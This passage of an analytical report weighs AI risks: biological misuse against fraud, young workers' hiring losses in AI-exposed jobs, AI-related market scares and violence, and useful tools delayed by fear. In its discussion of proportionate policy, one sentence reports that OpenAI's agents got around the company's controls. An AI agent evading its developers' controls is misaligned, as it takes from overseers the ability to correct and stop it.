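People can already count the losses from fraud in dollars and those from data theft mostly in stolen records. There is no comparable figure for persuasion outside fraud. The case for concern about biological weapons rests almost entirely on the potential scale of an event that has not happened.

The forecasts allow a rough comparison with fraud. An increase in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points, would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people. At the two rates implied by MIT FutureTech's severity scale, $1 million and $100,000 per death, the added risk is equivalent to $1.2 billion or $120 million a year. The FBI's $893 million lies between them. But an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people, and the FBI's total covers only reported losses but includes fraud that would have happened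 without AI.

Cyberattacks belong on both sides of this comparison because criminals are already using AI agents to steal data, and an attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid could pass the $1.4 billion threshold for a national-level event in a single day. AISI's simulation of industrial technology makes such an attack more plausible, but AISI doesn't estimate how likely one is against real defences. Some writers conclude from the thefts that people misusing AI will become a danger before AI systems themselves do.

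If risks are ranked by how much harm effort can prevent, biological misuse might come above fraud, even if fraud costs more. By the median expert's figures, safeguards and DNA screening would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds to the risk. Measures against fraud would have to work against far more people, who can easily try again after each failure.

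## Lost jobs and lower earnings

AI can disrupt jobs without anyone breaking the law, as in fraud, or being careless, as when a lawyer submits a fake citation to a court. A company can buy an AI system that works as intended, use it lawfully and stop hiring the people who used to do the work.

### How many workers a firm still needs

AI usually takes over some of the tasks in a job before it can do the whole job. Suppose a publisher employs 100 writers, and AI lets each of them produce 25% more. The number it then needs depends on how much it can sell:

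Workers needed = output sold ÷ output per worker

The publisher needs 80 writers if sales stay the same, 88 if lower prices raise sales by 10%, and 112 if sales rise by 40%. Banks can likewise choose to get the same work from smaller junior teams or keep the teams and do more, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026).

A publisher that has 100 writers but needs only 80 may never dismiss anyone, because it can stop hiring and wait for 20 to leave. The people it would have hired lose out, but layoff counts don't include them. Pay can also fall as more applicants compete for each opening, or rise for remaining staff whom AI makes more valuable.

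The prospects of people who lose their jobs depend on the openings elsewhere. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market in which firms can hire AI workers at 70% of the human wage. In the simulation, 94% of dismissed people eventually found work again, but the arrival of AI raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. AI workers applied for jobs far more often than people and won many of the openings. Even when dismissals were banned, fewer people had jobs than in a market without AI. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they illustrate how AI could raise unemployment but don't measure its effect in real labour markets.

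New jobs may also come from firms that don't exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses the history of 84 US industries from 1978 to 1998 to explain why job losses appear before new jobs do. Existing firms can cut staff as soon as a technology works, while new firms add jobs gradually as they start up.

The AI boom has created some jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that US factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of data centres. These jobs raise total employment but are little help to graduates who trained as programmers.

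### US job figures at the end of 2026

National figures show no collapse in employment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The fall is less encouraging than it looks, because 178,000 people left the workforce. Over the year, the economy added an average of 70,000 jobs a month, up from 9,700 in 2025. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in the latest week, the fewest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday lowered the number slightly.

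US employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from a year earlier, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts that employers blamed on AI rose from 54,694 to 142,393, or 21% of the total, according to *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026), a report on the same data by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The monthly number of these cuts varies widely, from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm notes that consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI.

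Over eleven months, these cuts add up to fewer people than filed first-time benefit claims in that one quiet week. The count is also a poor measure of what AI caused, because it records announced plans, some of which run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. An employer may also prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary. But the count leaves out every job that a firm quietly decided not to fill.

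### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence that AI is affecting jobs is strongest for reduced hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

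Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended at 89% of its starting level, which is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had kept pace. Nearly half of this widely quoted 19% gap is growth that never happened, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss.

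Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in these jobs did not leave at a higher rate. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate offers, more easily than knowledge gained from experience. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work.

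Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no evidence of widespread displacement, and they call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Caution is warranted partly because the result for young workers depends heavily on which other factors the analysis accounts for. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed groups, using firms with records back to 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

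| Adjusted for | Gap, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the range then includes zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI. According to an article on Money, a personal finance site, nearly 40% of the US workforce has a bachelor's degree, but only 22% of jobs required one in 2021. But if AI is replacing the kind of work graduates do, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller divergence.

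### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Juniors who work from home take more of a senior employee's time to supervise and learn more slowly, so the firm gains less from training them. The jobs that people can do from home, such as software development, are mostly the ones exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by suitability for remote work and by exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77, so a study of one can easily pick up the effect of the other.

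Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

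The timing supports their case. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay on the study, notes that the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

Low adoption figures also make a very early effect of AI hard to believe. Employ America, a research group, cites the US Census Bureau's business survey, in which only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so later figures aren't directly comparable. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in which the question stayed the same. However, these figures count small and large firms equally, and they may miss employees who use AI without their employer's involvement. Brynjolfsson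 and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers use AI.

The best evidence against Lambert and Schindler's account is in the table above. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people employed in the US up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler look at how hiring divides between juniors and seniors in four countries up to 2025. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census working paper based on government records, supports parts of both accounts. It associates exposure to AI with fewer early-career hires across most sectors, but also reports that some shifts began around the start of the pandemic.

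Remote work may have started the decline and AI may have deepened it. The gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, when more firms were adopting AI and remote work was no longer new. None of these studies tests that sequence directly. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on employment, because their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hires.

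### Graduate unemployment and pay

If firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, one might expect unemployment among graduates to jump. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for one in the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They chose those months because new graduates enter the job market then, and 2026 because it may be the first year when enough workplaces use AI for an effect to show.

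Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*, a Greek article that draws on the Washington Post. That is within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for earlier summers since 2022. Recent graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included people who want a job but have stopped looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase over time. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, which suggests a cause other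 than AI.

Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the software firm's payroll, but he isn't unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42% of recent US graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, which the bank defines as working in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Such losses could be hidden in that share, but it was also high before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that AI caused them.

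Hiring at some heavy users of AI also counts against the idea that AI always replaces junior staff. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. But these firms may have been growing anyway, which would give them more money for both AI and recruits, and they may be taking business from competitors, who then hire less.

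Evidence of lower pay is weaker than evidence of reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting how many young workers they employed rather than those workers' base pay. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect in jobs exposed to AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that real hourly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about 3% for workers aged 30 to 49 and did not clearly change for those under 30.

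Freelancers have no salary to protect them, and they lost work and income quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release.

### Forecasts for the medium term

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in an earlier edition of the payroll study. The current trend is much slower. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 11% in 43 months, and at that pace it would be down by about 23% in May 2030. The two groups of jobs are not quite the same, but the decline would clearly have to speed up for Amodei's forecast to come true. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*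 (2026), he gives a range of one to five years for the job losses. He expects sufficiently capable AI sooner, but thinks many firms will take years to adopt it.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) assumed that AI would spread much more slowly. He treated about a fifth of all work tasks as exposed to AI and estimated that firms would find it profitable to automate slightly less than a quarter of those within ten years, or about 5% of all tasks. The profitability estimate came from research on computer vision, before AI agents could work alone for hours, so it may now be too low.

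AI may affect jobs more in the future even if its present effect is in doubt. The three economists NPR interviewed, including Humlum, disagree about how much AI affects jobs now, but all agree that a major shift in employment is under way. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects US job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, which he attributes to higher interest rates as well as AI.

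Speed matters because displaced workers need time to find other work. A rough formula shows the effect:

Extra unemployment = share of jobs lost each year × years it takes to find another

Suppose AI eliminates 5% of all jobs over ten years and each displaced worker needs six months to find a new one. Unemployment is then 0.25 percentage points higher than it would have been. If the same jobs disappear in two years, it is 1.25 points higher. If the search also takes 18 months, because so many people with the same skills are looking at once, it is 3.75 points higher. The number of jobs lost is the same in all three cases, but only the last would resemble a severe recession.

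### Comparing a lost job with a death

One way to compare job loss with an epidemic or a cyberattack on a hospital is to count the deaths that follow it. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) linked earnings records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to later death records. It focused on men with years of steady employment who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Studying mass layoffs helps separate the effect of job loss from that of poor health, because a firm that lays off much of its workforce at once is less likely to be singling out sick workers.

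In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, the yearly death rate was still 10% to 15% higher. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life if the increase lasted. Lower and less stable earnings accounted for much of the increase, so income support might prevent some of the deaths.

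A rise of 12% lies within the long-run range. Suppose 100,000 workers lose their jobs, and 4 in every 1,000 would normally die in a year:

Extra deaths a year = 100,000 × 0.004 × 0.12 = 48

The group would normally have 400 deaths but would instead have 448, which is 48 extra. In the first year, when the increase is 50% to 100%, it would have 200 to 400 extra deaths.

The financial loss may still be larger. If each of the 100,000 workers loses $10,000 in pay in a year, their combined loss is $1 billion. At $1 million per death, the higher of the two rates implied by MIT FutureTech's severity scale, 48 deaths add only $48 million. At $10 million per death, they add $480 million, about half the lost pay. Unlike the deaths, the lost pay is partly a transfer, because employers keep some of it as profit and customers may pay lower prices. An estimate of the loss to society has to subtract those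 gains, but an estimate of the loss to workers does not.

Past mass layoffs may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. Sullivan and von Wachter studied men who lost long-held jobs, many of them during a deep recession in a region where heavy industry was shrinking. The people most affected by AI so far are in their early twenties, and most of them were never hired rather than laid off. Their normal death rate is well below 4 in 1,000, and they have no long career to lose. With US unemployment at 4%, they can also find other work more easily. These differences suggest that 48 is too high for the current kind of disruption. It could be too low if AI later replaces experienced workers. A steelworker could at least look for a job at another mill, but an accountant whose skills AI has devalued would have the same problem at every firm.

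### Slow losses and sudden ones

The probability of labour disruption is high because some has already happened, at least to freelancers. It could also affect many people, since the two most exposed groups of occupations in the payroll data accounted for about 57% of the jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. A catastrophic epidemic would be far worse for its victims, but the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of one at 0.3% a year.

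Where labour disruption ranks among AI risks depends on how the analyst treats gradual losses from which some people recover. If AI cost a million workers $5,000 each per year for four years, the total loss would be $20 billion, equal to the loss from a hypothetical one-day cyberattack of that size. A ranking by expected harm would put the two level if they were equally likely. Many people would still put the attack first, because it leaves no time to prepare and could set off other failures. A gradual loss gives workers time to change occupation and governments time to help them, but it can also go on for years before anyone treats it as an emergency.

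The total loss depends on how many workers recover their former pay. If all of them do so after four years, the loss stops at $20 billion. If a quarter of them go on losing $5,000 a year for another twenty years, it rises to $45 billion. Lambert and Schindler warn that people who miss the first years of a career may suffer lasting damage, and that firms will later lack experienced staff. Nobody can yet say how many of today's young workers will recover, since the payroll data cover less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

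## Panic about AI

In a panic about AI, people do harm by reacting too strongly. They may sell their shares, attack somebody or pass a bad law. Slow job losses, by contrast, may get too little attention.

### How alarm spreads

People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this habit can turn one striking event into a widespread belief. The media repeat the story, and people who keep hearing about the danger come to think it likely. They talk about it, which makes it more familiar to others, until investors, voters or legislators act.

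People join such an "availability cascade" for two reasons. Those who know little about a danger may reasonably treat other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but hide them to win approval or avoid criticism. A senator who privately finds a warning exaggerated may endorse it once most of his colleagues have.

Sensible people can mislead one another about AI risk. Suppose people take turns saying whether a new AI model is dangerous, and both answers seem equally likely at first. Each person has a private clue that is right 60% of the time and hears all the earlier answers. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even if his own clue points to "safe", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after him should do the same, so a thousand people may agree based on the evidence of only two. If the model is in fact safe, the group will still settle on "dangerous" about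 31% of the time, assuming that anyone with evenly balanced evidence follows his own clue. One person judging alone would be wrong 40% of the time. If the model is dangerous, the group will wrongly settle on "safe" just as often as it makes the opposite mistake.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades, whether for selfish or altruistic reasons. They add that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A cascade therefore explains why a belief spread but doesn't show that the belief is false.

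Some dangers alarm people more easily than others. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, defines a "dread risk" as an unlikely event that kills many people at once. Citing the psychologist Paul Slovic, he notes that people avoid such risks more than dangers that kill as many people over a longer period. Few Americans avoid hospitals, although preventable medical errors there killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year. In Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, Slovic says people tend to judge risks by their emotional reactions, a shortcut that often works well. Human extinction caused by AI would be the most extreme dread risk, while bad advice from chatbots is more like the medical errors. The public is therefore likely to worry more about extinction than about bad advice, regardless of which has the greater expected harm.

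*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Slovic's work, concludes that sensible policy follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgements. That approach works for air travel, but there are no statistics on catastrophes caused by misaligned AI.

Researchers who study disasters have generally found that mass panic, by which they mean headlong flight, is rare. In fires and bombings, most people leave in an orderly way, and many stop to help strangers. This finding is compatible with Kuran and Sunstein's theory, because a cascade can consist of many calm decisions based on the same mistake. But it is a reason to doubt that faked videos would often start stampedes.

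### A resignation with 142 million views

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (*Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, International Business Times).

Within about 36 hours, his warning had reached 142 million views on X alone and politicians had responded, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in the AI race, said guardrails were needed.

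Much of this fits the theory. Axios notes that Anthropic's chief executive and many others had been giving similar warnings for years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His agreement may not be independent confirmation, because the two men had worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Kuran and Sunstein point out that cascades can also form within small groups.

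Yet members of Congress were also reacting to the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, which had already alarmed them and was new evidence about what agents might do. Coxon also had no obvious financial motive. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, although staff must stay six for their shares to vest. Both he and Hubinger said that current models pose no threat of extinction, which is easy to miss in a warning about the end of the decade.

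After 36 hours, the politicians had made statements and planned a meeting, so there was no new law to reverse. An earlier wave of alarm lasted longer. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of extinction warnings, traces it from two open letters in 2023 to a backlash the next year. California's governor vetoed SB-1047, which AI safety groups backed and which would have made developers liable for some harms. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the panic had peaked and subsided, but less than two years later Coxon's warning spread further than she could have expected.

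### A fake explosion and a fictional crisis

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. Just after 10 a.m., the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.3%. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) calls this possibly the first time an AI-generated image moved the stock market.

The local fire department denied before 10:30 that there had been an explosion. Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, writes that local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes. The New Arab (2023) reports that the market was disturbed for a few minutes, and Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) reports that the index quickly rebounded as news of the hoax emerged. Those who sold at the lowest price lost money, but their buyers gained about as much,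 so the loss to society was small.

The officials could end that scare by checking whether the Pentagon was burning, but nobody could check the scenario that frightened investors in February 2026, because it was set in June 2028. Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, had published a 7,000-word story in which AI agents have replaced so many white-collar workers that consumer spending collapses. Citrini described it as a scenario, not a prediction, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Slashdot.

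The story appeared on a Sunday, and on Monday, 23 February, the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM lost 13% and that three software firms, Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, each lost more than 9%. It was IBM's worst day in 25 years, according to The Edge Singapore.

Citrini was probably only one cause of the dip. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". TheStreet Pro also blames uncertainty about President Trump's tariffs. AllMind AI's *IBM's rout, 'ghost' GDP*, a summary on a financial news aggregator, attributes IBM's fall to an announcement in which Anthropic suggested that its programming agent could modernise software written in COBOL, an old language used on IBM's mainframes. Investors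 were already nervous. Fortune (2026) reports that fears about AI had helped push the S&P 500 down 1.6% on 12 February, when the software company AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value despite a higher profit than analysts expected.

The same mixture of causes makes it hard to say how long the effect lasted. If the shares later recovered, it might be because of better news about tariffs or products rather than fading fear of the scenario. The wider worry had already come and gone several times over about a year.

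### Threats and violence

Some opponents of AI have turned to violence. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian article on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two attacks in the US in April 2026. In one of them, on 6 April, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Police had announced no arrest by late October.

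Prosecutors allege that four days after the shooting, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The bottle set fire to a gate. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that nobody was injured and that the state charges include two counts of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty.

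The evidence of motive is stronger in this case. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". PauseAI, a group that campaigns against advanced AI development, confirmed that he had posted 34 messages on its online forum. It found no explicit call to violence in them, though one had been ambiguous enough to flag. The Future of Life Institute, which also warns of extinction, condemned the attack. Fear of AI may not fully explain the attack, since ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about his mental health emerged at a July hearing.

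The Indianapolis shooting is harder to classify as panic about AI. Residents had objected to the data centre's water use, electricity demand and pollution, which are objections they could also have raised to a factory. Two days after the firebomb, someone in a car appeared to fire at Altman's house. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports two arrests but gives no motive, so this incident shouldn't count as anti-AI violence without further evidence.

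CSIS considers both attacks it studied to be terrorism, but found no link between them and no coordinated campaign. Most opposition is peaceful. Tension over data centres has continued, however. In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings in several communities.

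### Extra road deaths after September 2001

Fear can lead to deaths without any violence. Gigerenzer studied how Americans traveled after terrorists crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, and proposed that many drove because they were afraid to fly and that some of them died on the road.

He could not count these travellers directly, so he looked for a pattern in national figures. Airline passenger miles fell by 20% in October, 17% in November and 12% in December from the same months of 2000. If people were driving instead, road traffic should have risen suddenly after the attacks, mostly on the rural interstate highways used for long trips, and then returned to normal as the memory faded. The table shows the change in miles driven from a year earlier.

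| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Gigerenzer then compared fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000. He raised this baseline by nine crashes a month because crashes in 2001 were already slightly above it before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. Fatal crashes killed an average of 1.06 people each, so he estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers killed on the four planes.

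The timing is persuasive, but the exact number is less so. A normal year had roughly 36,000 fatal crashes, or 2,500 to 3,500 a month, so the surplus was about 4%. Driving had grown only about two percentage points faster than before the attacks. Either the additional trips were more dangerous than average, or something else caused part of the increase. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a published response to an earlier version of the estimate, raises the possibility of an "ecological fallacy", drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a whole population. The totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

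How people respond to fear also depends on their alternatives. After bombers killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism may explain the difference. After the London bombings of 2005, people took the Underground less, and *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) examined whether cycling accidents increased.

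Nobody has documented a comparable death toll from fear of AI. By analogy with fear of flying, any toll would depend on what people used instead of AI. A patient who stops asking a chatbot may be safer if they see a doctor instead, but perhaps not if they ask nobody. Gigerenzer thinks information could cheaply prevent some deaths among people who drive to avoid flying, and suggests telling travellers that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking a non-stop flight. AI researchers have no equally reliable comparison to offer the public.

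### Telling panic from justified alarm

Calling a reaction "panic" assumes that the danger is small, which is often the point in dispute. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, list signs of panic in writing about AI, such as quasi-religious language, references to *The Terminator*, sweeping demands for regulation and silence about the costs. They work for or with groups that oppose heavy regulation, but they concede that the label does not make a technology harmless. Most of their signs concern how people write, and an accurate warning about extinction would probably also sound apocalyptic, so these signs are weak evidence that a warning is wrong.

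It is more useful to judge the response by whether it was proportionate to what people knew at the time and whether they could undo it. A false alarm isn't always panic, since evacuating a school after a credible bomb threat is sensible even if there turns out to be no bomb.

For a precaution, the first question has a break-even point:

Break-even probability = cost of the response ÷ (loss if the danger is real × share of the loss prevented)

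A response that people can undo needs less evidence to justify it than one they can't. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss that could occur only in the first year. If legislators can repeal the rule after that year, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1%. If they cannot repeal it for ten years, it costs $10 billion, and the probability has to be above 10%.

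A similar calculation helps to judge the February share sales, although they were not a precaution for society. The percentage fall in a share price should equal the rise in the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the fraction of the company's value that the outcome would destroy. If Citrini's crisis would halve IBM's value, a 13% fall implies that investors thought the crisis 26 percentage points more likely than before. A story with no new data could hardly justify that increase, though news of a direct competitor to part of IBM's business might justify some of the fall. The Dow's fall of about 1.6% is easier to defend. If the crisis would cut share prices by 40%, its probability needed to rise by only four percentage points. Investors could also buy their shares back the next day, at the risk of paying more. The market as a whole may have overreacted, but any error was modest and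 mostly reversible. Whether investors overreacted in selling IBM depends on how much of its fall Citrini's story caused.

The response to Coxon included measures that impose very different burdens. A Senate briefing takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, so it is proportionate even if the danger is remote. A requirement that developers be able to shut down their systems also seems proportionate, since OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls and Congress could repeal the requirement later.

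A ban on improving AI models, which Coxon suggested as a temporary measure, is much harder to judge. Suppose it cost $1 trillion and reduced the chance of extinction by a tenth. Stix and colleagues marked extinction on their chart at about $550 trillion, so the ban would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction without it were above 1.8%. Hubinger puts that chance at more than 10%, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would consider the ban a costly panic. A government could lift the ban later, but it could not recover the lost time or the benefits that people had gone without.

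If supporters replied that extinction is the least reversible outcome, their argument would justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the danger. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that precautions create hazards of their own, so nobody can be cautious about everything.

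## Useful applications that are delayed or abandoned

A precaution can deprive people of something that would have helped them. Hardly anyone complains about this loss, because a patient rarely learns that a tool his hospital turned down would have caught his tumour. Estimating the loss requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the precaution.

### Calculating the loss

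Lost benefit = years of delay × uses per year × net benefit per use − harm the delay prevents

The net benefit of an AI application is how much better off it leaves people than the next best option would, after costs. The harm a delay prevents includes damage from faults that developers fix in the meantime.

Suppose fear of lawsuits keeps hospitals from using a scan-reading tool for two years. They would have used it on a million scans a year at a net benefit of $20 each, so patients and hospitals miss out on $40 million. If the maker fixes a fault during the delay that would have done $15 million of harm, the loss falls to $25 million, but if the fault would have done $60 million of harm, the delay leaves people $20 million better off.

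When a company abandons a useful application, people go without its benefits until someone offers a substitute, which may happen quickly if the company has competitors. A delay is a chilling effect only if it is caused by fear, liability or restrictions, and not if the tool doesn't work yet.

### Why people go without a useful tool

Users may distrust a useful application. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission, a US state agency, cites a survey in which more than seven in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully automated vehicle. More than eight in ten would not let their children or loved ones ride in one.

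Fear of liability can stop a company from selling a product that would prevent accidents. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 crashes a year, and their own insurers pay for them. Driverless cars from a single company would cause only 20, but the company, which now pays nothing, would have to pay for all of them.

A good safety record should reduce this fear. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers in general, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Insurers have no such record for a new medical tool.

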